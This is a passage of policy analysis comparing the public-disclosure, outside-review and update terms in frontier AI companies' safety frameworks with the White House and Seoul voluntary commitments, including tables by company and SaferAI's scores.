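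Outsiders know least about that last part. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observed that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, so customers, governments and the public may not trust them to. It argued for compliance reviews, in which a company hires an independent party to check whether it follows its framework, and noted that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commission them.

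Commitment VIII has some value even with the words "if at all". If every signatory answered it clearly, readers could see which companies submit to outside review, and a company might find it awkward to publish the answer "nobody". But this works only if companies answer all three parts separately. A sentence such as "we consult external experts" would sound reassuring without showing whether those experts had tested a model, commented on the framework, or checked compliance with it.

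The commitment names governments, civil society, academics and the public as possible external actors. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation, described civil society's representation at the summit as minimal and reported that companies had sent legal representatives rather than chief executives.

### The case for the Seoul text

Despite these weaknesses, the Seoul commitments are valuable mainly because they moved disclosure from single models to a company's whole method. A White House report comes after the company has built the model and usually after it has decided to release it. Readers learn what the tests found, but the company hasn't said beforehand what result would have stopped the release. Under a framework with thresholds, the company says in advance what it would consider too dangerous, so outsiders can compare any test results it later publishes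 with that statement. The Seoul text supports this comparison by noting that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", a more demanding standard for thresholds than any the White House set for reports.

Readers need a company's thresholds to judge whether a score is alarming, and its results to check whether it is keeping to those thresholds. Companies that signed both pledges promised to disclose both, although in the Seoul text alone the promise to disclose results rests on the loose wording of commitment VII.

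The fixed date for frameworks also helped. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, credited the Seoul commitments with recognising the importance of frameworks at a time when only a handful of companies had published one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the aim as encouraging companies to identify "redlines" for concerning capabilities and to plan what to do if a model crossed them. In the UK government's press release, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed this feature and said international agreement on such red lines was vital.

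The Seoul commitments also drew many more companies from outside the United States. Only two of the sixteen White House signatories had their headquarters abroad, Cohere in Canada and Stability AI in Britain, compared with nine of the twenty Seoul signatories. Eight of those nine had not signed the White House text. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) considered the participation of both Chinese and American companies particularly significant, given the two countries' different approaches to regulating technology. Wilhelm found the Seoul commitments reflected in China's AI Safety Commitments, which suggests the wording had some influence beyond the companies that signed it.

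By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three from China, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The commitments still gave outsiders an agreed promise to hold those eight companies to.

### What the sponsors and critics said in 2024

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said the commitments would ensure that leading companies provide "transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI". "Plans" is narrower than "implementation", the word used in commitment VII. Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean minister of science, expected companies to put effective safety measures in place throughout development and use, but did not mention disclosure. At the close of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said the companies' task was to set thresholds of risk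 "beyond which they won't release their models", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Two of the thirteen company representatives and advisers quoted in the UK government's press release mentioned transparency. David Zapolsky of Amazon agreed that companies should be open about how they manage risks and honour their commitments, and Kiril Evtimov of G42 referred to "transparent governance". Academics paid more attention to transparency. Gillian Hadfield, who studies technology and law at the University of Toronto, said the public and government leaders lacked the visibility to assess the risks of frontier models. She welcomed the commitments because they increased transparency and were flexible, though much of that flexibility comes from the loose wording that makes commitment VII hard to enforce.

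Donelan told the Financial Times (2024) that the voluntary agreements made at Bletchley Park had been working, and she repeated the government's view that it was too early to consider legislation. A spokesperson for her department told Computer Weekly that the agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access to models.

Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told TechRepublic that the real test would be how well companies followed through and how transparent they were about it, and that he had seen no mention of consequences. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that companies would be "determining what is safe and what is dangerous" and then voluntarily choosing what to do about it. She was talking about thresholds, but her objection applies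 equally to the exception clause, which lets companies decide what the public may know.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* made the fullest argument for binding law. It accepted that the commitments, if companies kept them, would largely achieve a key goal of some campaigners, which was to get companies to adopt and follow safety frameworks. It argued that this was still insufficient because companies could break voluntary promises "without serious repercussions" and would face commercial pressure to do so. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised xAI and had said in the UK government's press release that the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

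A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied that a company that breaks one looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own employees, and may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. Teams and procedures set up to keep a promise are also hard to dismantle. These consequences matter, but most arise only when someone outside the company finds out. A company that quietly skipped a risk assessment would face few of them unless it had published enough under commitment VII for others to notice.

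## Did the White House pledge shape the first safety frameworks?

Three companies published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's took effect on 19 September 2023, OpenAI's came out on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind's followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (DeepMind's parent company) had signed the White House commitments in July 2023.

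The White House had asked companies for public reports on new models, but not for safety frameworks. A company writing down its safety procedures for the first time could still easily have included the reporting promise. Anthropic included part of it, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind left it out.

### What each company promised to disclose

Anthropic (2023) organised version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A model at a higher level needs stricter safeguards. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. Four of the promises in the policy involve telling the public something:

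1. to publish model cards for "significant new models", describing "capabilities, limitations, evaluations, and intended use cases";
2. to share evaluation results publicly after deployment "where possible", sometimes in the first model card and sometimes later, if a delay "serves a broad safety interest";
3. to record any change to the policy in the document before putting it into effect;
4. to publish fuller lists of its security measures once the research organisation RAND had released a report on protecting model weights.

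Anthropic's promise on model cards covers more models than the White House pledge does, because Anthropic's applies regardless of how a model compares with the industry frontier. It also applies at higher safety levels, because each level adds to the safeguards of the one below.

Anthropic clearly promised to disclose the results of its safety evaluations "where possible", while the White House wording leaves open whether results are included. But "where possible" is a looser exception than the White House's "responsible to publicly disclose", because it might cover legal or commercial obstacles as well as safety concerns. Anthropic also set no limit on how long it could delay disclosure.

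The promise on updates is stricter than the one the Seoul signatories later made, because a change has to appear in the document before it takes effect, but looser because Anthropic did not promise to give its reasons except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building ever more powerful models. Anthropic said it might then loosen the policy substantially and would publicly make the case for doing so "to the extent possible".

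Much of the most useful information stays inside the company. A Responsible Scaling Officer reports every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body, on how well Anthropic is carrying out the policy, "explicitly noting any deficiencies". Anthropic said its procedural promises were a way to ensure "verifiable compliance", but outsiders would need that quarterly report to verify compliance, and Anthropic did not promise to publish it. Access to some test results is also restricted. At ASL-3, the next level up, Anthropic planned to share red-teaming results with other AI developers, subject to security and legal constraints.

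OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has no term on disclosure to the public. Its central tool is a Scorecard, which rates a model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI rates each model before and after applying safeguards. It may deploy only models that score medium or below after safeguards.

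The Scorecard would make a good public report, but OpenAI printed only a mock-up, with invented ratings and "X%" in place of the results, and did not promise to publish a real one. Under a clause headed "Internal visibility", the board and OpenAI's own staff may see the framework's reports and decisions, with redactions where needed. Independent auditors are to check the Scorecard evaluations, but OpenAI did not promise to publish their findings. The framework mentions system cards once, in a list of safety processes that OpenAI already had in place.

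The only promise about publication in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 1.0, is to publish "substantive revisions as appropriate", which lets the company decide what counts as substantive and when publication is appropriate. The framework describes "early warning evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability, but Google DeepMind did not promise to publish the results. It said only that it was "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies", which it did not name, when a model reached a threshold.

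The table compares these terms with the contents that the White House pledge requires.

| What the White House pledge asks for | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report on each significant new model | Model cards for significant new models | No promise; mentions system cards as existing practice | No promise |
| Safety evaluations | In model cards; results "where possible", sometimes late | Scorecard for the board and staff | No promise |
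| Limitations | In model cards | No promise | No promise |
| Effects on fairness and bias | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Results of adversarial testing | No separate promise | No promise | No promise |

### Four tests of influence

The frameworks do not explain where each clause came from, so outsiders have to infer any influence from indirect evidence. Four tests help:

- Citation: did the company mention the White House commitments in its framework?
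- Wording: did it reuse phrases from them?
- Timing: did the company make the promise after it signed, and was the practice new?
- Rival causes: would something else explain the promise just as well?

The tests differ in strength. A citation of the pledge is easy to check, but a company benefits from presenting its work as keeping a promise to the president. Shared wording is better evidence if the phrase is so unusual that two writers would be unlikely to choose it independently. Timing can rule out influence but can't establish it. The search for other causes matters most, because a plausible alternative weakens whatever evidence the other tests have found.

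### Citations

Anthropic mentioned the White House commitments several times. It wrote that its ASL-2 deployment measures, which include the promise on model cards, "overlap substantially" with them. This links the pledge to the model card promise, but an overlap does not show which came first. Anthropic also said it still maintained the White House commitments, so it saw the policy as adding to them, not replacing them.

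In the post announcing the policy, Anthropic also treated the White House commitments as something to improve on. It said it would not deploy an ASL-3 model that showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse when experts tried to misuse it, and contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which is what the White House had obtained two months earlier.

OpenAI linked its framework to the White House pledge most directly, calling it "one more way" of meeting the voluntary commitments the company had made in July 2023. The claim is plausible for the commitment on red-teaming, since much of the framework concerns testing for dangerous abilities. The framework does not advance the commitment on public reporting, because it contains no public disclosure term and adds nothing to what OpenAI had already promised to publish.

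*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), Google DeepMind's announcement, does not mention the White House. It instead cites Google's own AI Principles, which it describes as "at the heart" of the company's work.

### Wording

Anthropic's policy includes a passage clearly copied from the White House commitments, but it concerns security. In the third commitment, companies promised to protect model weights by, among other things, "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Anthropic used the same twelve words, repeated the phrases "robust insider threat detection program" and "an appropriately secure environment", and credited "our commitments earlier this year".

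Anthropic's promise on model cards shares some wording with the White House pledge. Anthropic wrote of "significant new models" where the White House had written of "new significant model public releases", and both texts put "capabilities" and "limitations" side by side. These words are common in the field, though "significant" is some evidence of borrowing, because Anthropic could have promised a card for every new model. Other parts of Anthropic's sentence come from earlier work on model cards. The White House called the documents "reports" and never used the term "model card", and "intended use" was part of the model card that Mitchell and her colleagues proposed in 2018. If Anthropic worked from the White House text here, it changed the wording far more than it did in the passage on security.

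The only close parallel in the White House text to the promise to share evaluation results is the general idea of an exception. The White House did not mention delay.

OpenAI echoed the White House in one phrase, "safety, security and trust", the three principles of the July document. It used the phrase to describe the commitments, not to make a new promise. Google DeepMind took the name of its approach, "Responsible Capability Scaling", from the British government, which had introduced the term the previous October.

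The overlap in the risks they cover is weaker evidence that the pledge shaped the frameworks. All three frameworks cover biological threats, cyberattacks and autonomous action, including self-replication, and the White House had listed similar areas for red-teaming. But the companies may have influenced the White House list, or both may have drawn on the same experts. ARC Evals, which specialised in testing whether models could replicate on their own, helped Anthropic write its tests.

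### Timing

Anthropic's policy took effect 60 days after the White House announcement, OpenAI's framework came five months after the announcement, and Google DeepMind's came after ten. All three could therefore have drawn on the pledge, but Anthropic had very little time if it started from nothing. By 19 September it had a 22-page, board-approved policy, written with "substantial advice" from ARC Evals. It seems more likely that Anthropic was already working on the policy in July and then added the White House material, which would fit the passages on security. Anthropic did not say when it began the work.

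Anthropic was already publishing model cards. In September 2023, it wrote the practice into a document that it could not change without its board's approval.

### ARC Evals and the idea of a framework

The best alternative explanation for the frameworks as a whole is the influence of ARC Evals, the team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. Anthropic said it had designed its policy in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the center's founder, Paul Christiano, were then developing. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the idea. ARC Evals published an explanation of responsible scaling policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect.

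The other two companies also credited ARC Evals, the only outside influence that all three acknowledged. OpenAI praised organisations that had published responsible scaling policies and linked to ARC Evals' explanation of them. Google DeepMind cited the same explanation, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and thanked METR for its expertise.

ARC Evals' influence explains the frameworks' system of thresholds and tests, which has no equivalent in the White House commitments. It explains Anthropic's promise of model cards less well, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI also drew on ARC Evals' ideas but did not promise model cards. The structure of Anthropic's policy and its promise of model cards may well have had different sources.

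### The British request of autumn 2023

Before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas they were asked to cover and links to replies from the seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July, with Google DeepMind in place of Google. The UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists only six, leaving out Inflection.

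Six of the nine areas correspond to White House commitments and appear in almost the same order.

| Area in the British request | Closest White House commitment |
|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | None |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 1, red-teaming |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 2, information sharing, and 6, public reporting |
| Security controls, including for model weights | 3, protecting model weights |
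| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 4, outside discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 5, marking AI-generated content |
| Research on the risks of AI | 7, research on societal risks |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | None |
| Data input controls and audits | None |

The most likely explanation is that British officials started from the White House list and added to it. They had reason to know the list well, since the White House had consulted Britain before announcing the commitments. The officials also said that publishing the policies would show how companies were "putting into practice AI safety commitments".

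The most important addition was responsible capability scaling, under which companies would write what amounts to a safety framework, including whom they would notify if they found a risk. The UK government said several companies were already doing this, so it was spreading an existing idea. Its companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, set out voluntary practices for each of the nine areas.

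Donelan's request cannot account for Anthropic's policy. The late October press release dated the request to September, so even if she wrote on the first of that month, Anthropic would have had less than three weeks to draft the policy and get it through the board. Anthropic replied in a letter dated 5 October, later published as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, and by then it had a finished policy to describe under "responsible capability scaling". Still, Anthropic said that emerging policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States had influenced it, so it was paying attention to governments before the request arrived.

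The British summit influenced OpenAI more than the White House pledge did, at least on timing. On 26 October 2023, OpenAI (2023) published an update for the summit, reporting progress on its July commitments and describing the Preparedness Framework it was developing. The two governments' influences are hard to separate here because OpenAI was reporting to the British on commitments it had made to the White House.

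Google DeepMind is the company most clearly influenced by the British work. It cited the British paper first in its footnote on sources and adopted the paper's term. If the White House pledge influenced Google DeepMind's framework at all, it probably did so through this paper. But Google DeepMind adopted the part that British officials had added to the White House list, and its framework did not include the model reporting from the original list.

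The approaching Seoul summit may have determined when Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. One commentator, in the post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, hoped that the company had been "rushing to get something out" before the summit and would share stronger and more detailed material soon. That was a guess, but the timing makes it reasonable. Google DeepMind aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, when the Seoul signatories' frameworks were also due.

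### How much the pledge explains

The White House commitments clearly shaped Anthropic's policy on protecting model weights. They probably also helped turn Anthropic's habit of publishing model cards into a written promise, since Anthropic linked the two and some of the wording is similar. The case that they shaped the promise to share evaluation results is weaker, because a company that announces in advance which results would make it pause will have to decide whether to publish them even without a White House pledge.

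Comparing the Seoul signatories gives only limited evidence of whether the pledge shaped the first frameworks. Nine of the sixteen original signatories had agreed to the White House commitments in 2023. By METR's count, three of those nine (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed frameworks by the time of the summit, and none of the other seven signatories did. This would be expected if the pledge had encouraged companies to write frameworks, but these three were also among the developers with the most capable models and were in contact with ARC Evals, so they had other reasons to go first. The pledge alone was also not enough, since the other six White House signatories had no detailed frameworks by then.

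The evidence cannot show what Anthropic would have done without the pledge. It already published model cards and was writing a detailed safety policy, so it might have promised to continue anyway. An early draft of the policy, or an account from someone who wrote it, could show whether the pledge made a difference.

The pledge could still have influenced what OpenAI and Google DeepMind published without visibly affecting their frameworks. Both companies were already bound by Commitment 6 and may have seen no need to repeat it. OpenAI's passing reference to system cards as an existing process supports this reading.

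Repeating the promise in the framework would still have had some value, because OpenAI gave its board the power to overrule management's decisions under the framework. If the framework had included public reporting, the board could have reviewed a decision to release a model without a system card as a breach of the company's own rules. OpenAI later addressed disclosure more directly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the new version gave clearer guidance on how the company would "evaluate, govern, and disclose".

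### Fairness and bias

The first safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all left out the pledge's promise to discuss a model's effects on fairness and bias. Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI defined catastrophic risk similarly, as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. Google DeepMind wrote of "severe risks" without giving a figure.

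The companies did not claim that bias was unimportant. Anthropic called its policy complementary to its work on misinformation, bias and toxicity, and OpenAI mentioned its investment in mitigating bias as a separate part of its safety approach. Google DeepMind said its framework would complement Google's existing responsibility practices. OpenAI's persuasion category comes closest to a societal risk because it covers the use of models to influence elections, but a model reaches the "high" level only if it is as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a whole country.

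There is a good argument for keeping bias out of a safety framework. A framework sets a threshold at which a company stops and adds safeguards, which suits a danger that a model either can or cannot create. Bias is usually a matter of degree and depends on how people use the model, so it is much harder to say when a company should halt development. The British government did include bias in its wider guidance. The law firm Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes paper on emerging processes* reports that officials wanted companies to evaluate their models for bias and discrimination as well as for dangerous abilities such as weapons development.

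The omission matters to anyone who reads a framework to learn what a company has promised to disclose. If a company found that its new model ranked job applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from other groups, none of the three frameworks would require it to tell the public. Anthropic's promise of model cards comes closest, because Anthropic could describe the bias there as a limitation, but the policy does not require Anthropic to test for it. Under the White House pledge, a company with a model in scope should discuss the problem in its report, and readers would have to look for it in the model card or system card.

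## What did the frameworks written for the Seoul deadline promise to disclose?

The Seoul signatories had until the French summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Twelve of the twenty had one by the end of 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had theirs before they signed. Few companies used their frameworks to replace the loose Seoul transparency commitments with something specific, such as a list of what they would publish about each new model and when.

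Anthropic wrote that version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, "also helps satisfy" the commitments it had made to the White House and at Seoul. It kept model cards among the basic safeguards for all its current models. It also promised to "publicly release key materials" on the evaluation and deployment of its models, with sensitive information removed. Anthropic decides which materials are key and which information is sensitive. Still, this promise is firmer than the one in version 1.0, which was to share evaluation results only "where possible".

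### Who missed the deadline

Companies announced over half of the known frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline was the French summit, which opened on 10 February, so companies announced these either in the six weeks before it or after it. xAI had only a draft in February and released its final version in August.

Eight signatories had no framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six of them: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Inflection from the United States, Mistral from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI and MiniMax understandably missed the deadline, having signed only three days before it, but they still had no framework ten months later. The other four on the list had known about the deadline since May 2024.

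The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for "on-device" AI, which runs on a user's phone or other hardware. METR lists both apart from the twelve, though it has also said they published "similar documents" in response to Seoul. The signatories had promised a framework focused on severe risks. IBM's summary is not one, and Samsung's framework probably isn't either. Counting one or both as publishers would leave seven or six non-publishers instead of eight.

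The count of eight is as of December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still gave it in the version presented in June 2026, but relied on the December figures, so the count would not include a company that published its first framework in 2026.

### The disclosure terms, company by company

The table covers eleven of the twelve companies. It leaves out OpenAI, whose framework at the deadline was still the December 2023 beta, which had no clause on public disclosure. The table's wording comes from clauses quoted in METR's December 2025 comparison and from a study by SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

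METR's list shows no revisions to eight of these frameworks, so their terms are the original ones. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had revised theirs, and the table dates any term from a later version. "None noted" means that neither METR nor SaferAI reports such a term. METR quotes only extracts, so the table may miss some terms.

| Company | What it will publish about its models, and when | Grounds for withholding | Part played by outsiders | Changes to the framework |
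|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Information on safety and security evaluations, at launch | None noted | None noted | Reviews it at least once a year |
| Anthropic | Model cards; key materials on evaluation and deployment; summaries of its assessments at deployment (May 2025) | Sensitive information | Experts advise on assessments; outside review of compliance about once a year (May 2025) | Publishes changes before they take effect, with a change log (May 2025) |
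| Cohere | Capabilities, evaluation results and limitations, in model cards and other documents; no date | None noted | Outsiders test security and take part in red-teaming | Will update it |
| G42 | Model documentation; no date | None noted | Experts advise on assessments; yearly outside audit of compliance and review of the framework | Leadership committee approves changes |
| Google DeepMind | No public promise; aims to tell governments about some dangerous models (September 2025) | Shares information only where this helps the development of safe AI (September 2025) | Optional advice on safeguards (September 2025) | Reviews it at least once a year (September 2025) |
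| Magic | Model documentation; its full set of safeguards, once it has finished implementing the policy | None noted | Advisers may help with tests | Board approves new thresholds, with outside advice |
| Meta | Model documentation; no date | None noted | Experts join risk assessments "where appropriate" | Expects to update it |
| Microsoft | Capabilities, limitations, evaluations and risk classification; no date | Information hazards; commercially sensitive information | No firm commitment | Publishes updates on adoption, "where appropriate" |
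| Naver | None noted | None noted | None noted | Will update it continuously |
| Nvidia | None noted | None noted | None noted | Will review and update it regularly |
| xAI | Evaluation results; no date (February 2025 draft) | None noted | External red teams test safeguards (February 2025 draft) | Intends to publish updates (August 2025) |

Only Amazon and Anthropic tie publication to the release of a model. The White House reporting pledge had set no deadline, and most companies did not add one in their frameworks.

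The last column has the weakest commitments. In the update clauses that METR quotes, no company repeats the Seoul promise to give reasons for changes. Anthropic comes closest, with a change log that shows what changed but need not explain why. Magic gave one reason in advance: it may raise its thresholds if public evidence shows that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. The Seoul promise still applies to all of them, but someone reading only the frameworks would not expect an explanation.

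### Three clauses in detail

Amazon promised that, in connection with the launch of a frontier model, it "will publish" in model documentation, such as its service cards, information about how it evaluated the model for safety and security. The sentence containing this promise has no exception clause, and anyone can check on launch day whether Amazon has published the information.

The promise is much looser about what Amazon has to disclose. "Information about" an evaluation could mean the full results or a sentence reporting that Amazon ran one. Amazon doesn't promise to publish scores or say how close the model came to one of its thresholds. It also decides which of its models are frontier models. A short paragraph in a service card would probably satisfy the promise as written.

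Microsoft promises to share information about a model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and the model's risk classification, but "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. These two conditions are close to the grounds for withholding in the Seoul exception clause. But Microsoft's clause lacks the Seoul balancing test, so on its face any degree of commercial sensitivity would justify withholding information.

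Microsoft's promised disclosures are more useful than Amazon's because they include a risk classification, which readers can compare with the definitions in Microsoft's framework. Microsoft rates a model as low, medium, high or critical for each kind of danger. For example, a model is "high" for weapons if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education who wants to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

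Microsoft rates a model both before and after applying safeguards, and the clause doesn't make clear which rating it will publish. Its executives approve deployment on the basis that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, so if Microsoft published only the rating after safeguards, readers would always see "low" or "medium". They couldn't tell a model that was "high" before safeguards from one that had never been dangerous, and that difference would matter a great deal if someone found a way around the safeguards.

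xAI's clause is a statement of intent. The company "aims to keep the public informed about our risk management policies" and intends to publish updates to its framework. This wording dates from August 2025. It concerns xAI's policies and says nothing about its models, and it sets no date or contents. It would be very hard to show that xAI had broken it, because a company can aim to do something and fail.

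xAI had been firmer elsewhere in its February 2025 draft, where it committed to share evaluation results and to have external red teams test its safeguards. The firmness of a single clause is therefore a poor guide to a whole framework. The same is true of Anthropic, which in its October 2024 policy used "will" for its key materials but only "hope" for six-monthly updates on whether its models could help with cyberattacks.

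### Telling governments instead of the public

Google DeepMind's main disclosure term, as of September 2025, applies if a model reaches one of the company's thresholds and "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company then aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" where this would help the development of safe AI.

Each condition narrows the promise. If Google DeepMind found that a model could give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack, added safeguards and judged them adequate, the risk would no longer be "unmitigated", and this clause would not require the company to tell anyone outside. If the safeguards then proved weaker than the company thought, the government would have had no earlier warning.

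Two other companies made more definite commitments to inform governments. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, said it would give more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates, and Anthropic said it would notify a US government entity if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Both commitments match the Seoul provision on giving home governments information that companies keep from the public. Anthropic's also has a clear trigger, since the company has to decide which level of protection each model needs.

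### Detailed reports for insiders

All twelve frameworks contain what METR calls accountability. Its definition includes publishing evaluation results or risk assessments, but a company can also qualify through internal arrangements alone. METR quotes a description of three internal Naver bodies that pass decisions up to the board, and a passage about Nvidia's separate risk teams and interviews with engineers, neither of which promises any public disclosure.

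Several companies did plan to write the kind of report that commitment VII, on how they carry out their other promises, seems to call for:

- Magic's board receives a quarterly report on how far the company has implemented its policy and how well its models perform on the benchmarks it uses as thresholds.
- G42 writes up detailed results of its capability evaluations at least every six months, for its governance board and leadership committee.
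- Amazon's testers report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
- Microsoft's executives receive the assessments of a model before and after safeguards, with a recommendation on whether to deploy it.

The companies would therefore have the information, and publishing a shortened version would take little extra work. Anthropic went furthest in this direction. By May 2025 it was promising public summaries of its internal reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. It also promised to periodically release information about possible breaches of its policy and other problems in carrying it out. No other company in METR's comparison promised to tell the public about its own lapses.

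Naver promised to test its most capable systems every three months, or whenever their performance increased sixfold. This is one of the most definite testing schedules in any framework, but Naver does not appear to have promised to publish the results.

### Comparing results between companies

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the British summary from just before the deadline, divides a framework into three parts, and METR's nine common elements fit well into them. Thresholds and testing belong to assessment; security, safeguards and halting conditions to mitigation; and accountability and updates to governance. The companies agreed most about mitigation and governance. For example, eleven of the twelve covered the security of model weights, but only nine said how often they would test.

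The differences in assessment affect what a published result means. Seven of the twelve companies said they would try to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing; the exceptions were Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. If one of these five reported that a model had failed a test on biological weapons, readers could not tell from its framework whether the model lacked the ability or the testers had not tried hard enough.

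*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out that companies use different risk tiers, thresholds, and safety margins between a test result and a threshold. G42 set its threshold for biological threats at a model that could help someone "with only introductory biology experience" develop a weapon, or help design a much more damaging new one. Microsoft's "high" rating begins with help for someone with a science education. A model that could help a biology graduate, but not a beginner, develop a known weapon would be "high" at Microsoft and could still be below G42's threshold. If both companies published only whether a model had crossed their threshold, comparing their reports would be misleading.

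Cohere's framework covers discrimination. The company also publishes evaluation results and limitations, and its usage policy sets out permitted uses. Cohere's disclosure commitment is therefore closer than most to the White House reporting pledge.

### Outside checks

G42 is the only company that clearly answers all three parts of commitment VIII, on the role of outsiders. It takes expert advice on its assessments, has outsiders review its framework every year, and commissions an annual external audit of whether it complies.

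Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but the review would not cover "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's capabilities before deploying it, without checking whether its conclusions were correct. This is less than a full audit but still useful, because skipping a step is one of the easier ways to break a promise under commercial pressure.

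Other companies gave partial answers. Meta involves external experts in risk assessment where it considers this appropriate, Magic's engineers may work with advisers on some tests, and Cohere uses outside firms to look for security weaknesses. These arrangements cover at most the first part of commitment VIII. Neither METR nor SaferAI quotes a company that said nobody outside was involved. Several companies left the subject out, which is less informative than saying that they involved nobody.

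G42's promises call for some caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so it is not an independent judge of it. SaferAI's researchers also suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. An annual audit would cost G42 less than it would cost OpenAI, which had far more dangerous capabilities to examine.

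### SaferAI's scores

The SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks. It scored each company on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores ran from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two other researchers checked the scores for consistency.

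| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |

The scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are for framework versions from later in 2025, so they do not reflect those companies' frameworks at the deadline. The other eight companies' scores are for their original frameworks.

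These are very low marks, but the standard was deliberately demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and the researchers call their criteria aspirational. A better comparison may be their "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion, which is 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance. The same could be done for disclosure. A company could publish at launch, as Amazon does, include risk classifications like Microsoft's, undergo a yearly audit like G42's and keep a change log like Anthropic's. Each of these terms is already in some company's framework, so the others would struggle to argue that they are impractical.

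The results on disclosure were better than the overall scores. For openness about evaluation results, which includes sharing them with governments and a company's own staff, Anthropic scored 77 per cent, Microsoft and OpenAI 64 per cent and Google DeepMind 43 per cent, and the lowest score was zero. For public reporting on risks, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each scored 75 per cent; Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Meta each scored 50 per cent; and Google DeepMind scored 25 per cent.

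The marks for public reporting are generous in places, because companies earn them for stating which risks they cover as well as for promising to publish information on their models. xAI's 75 per cent comes largely from its clear description of the dangers of advanced AI, which does little to help readers learn what xAI found when it tested a particular model.

No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression, so all of them scored zero on that criterion. Outsiders' involvement is much less useful to the public if the company can block publication of the results, but commitment VIII asks companies only to explain that involvement.

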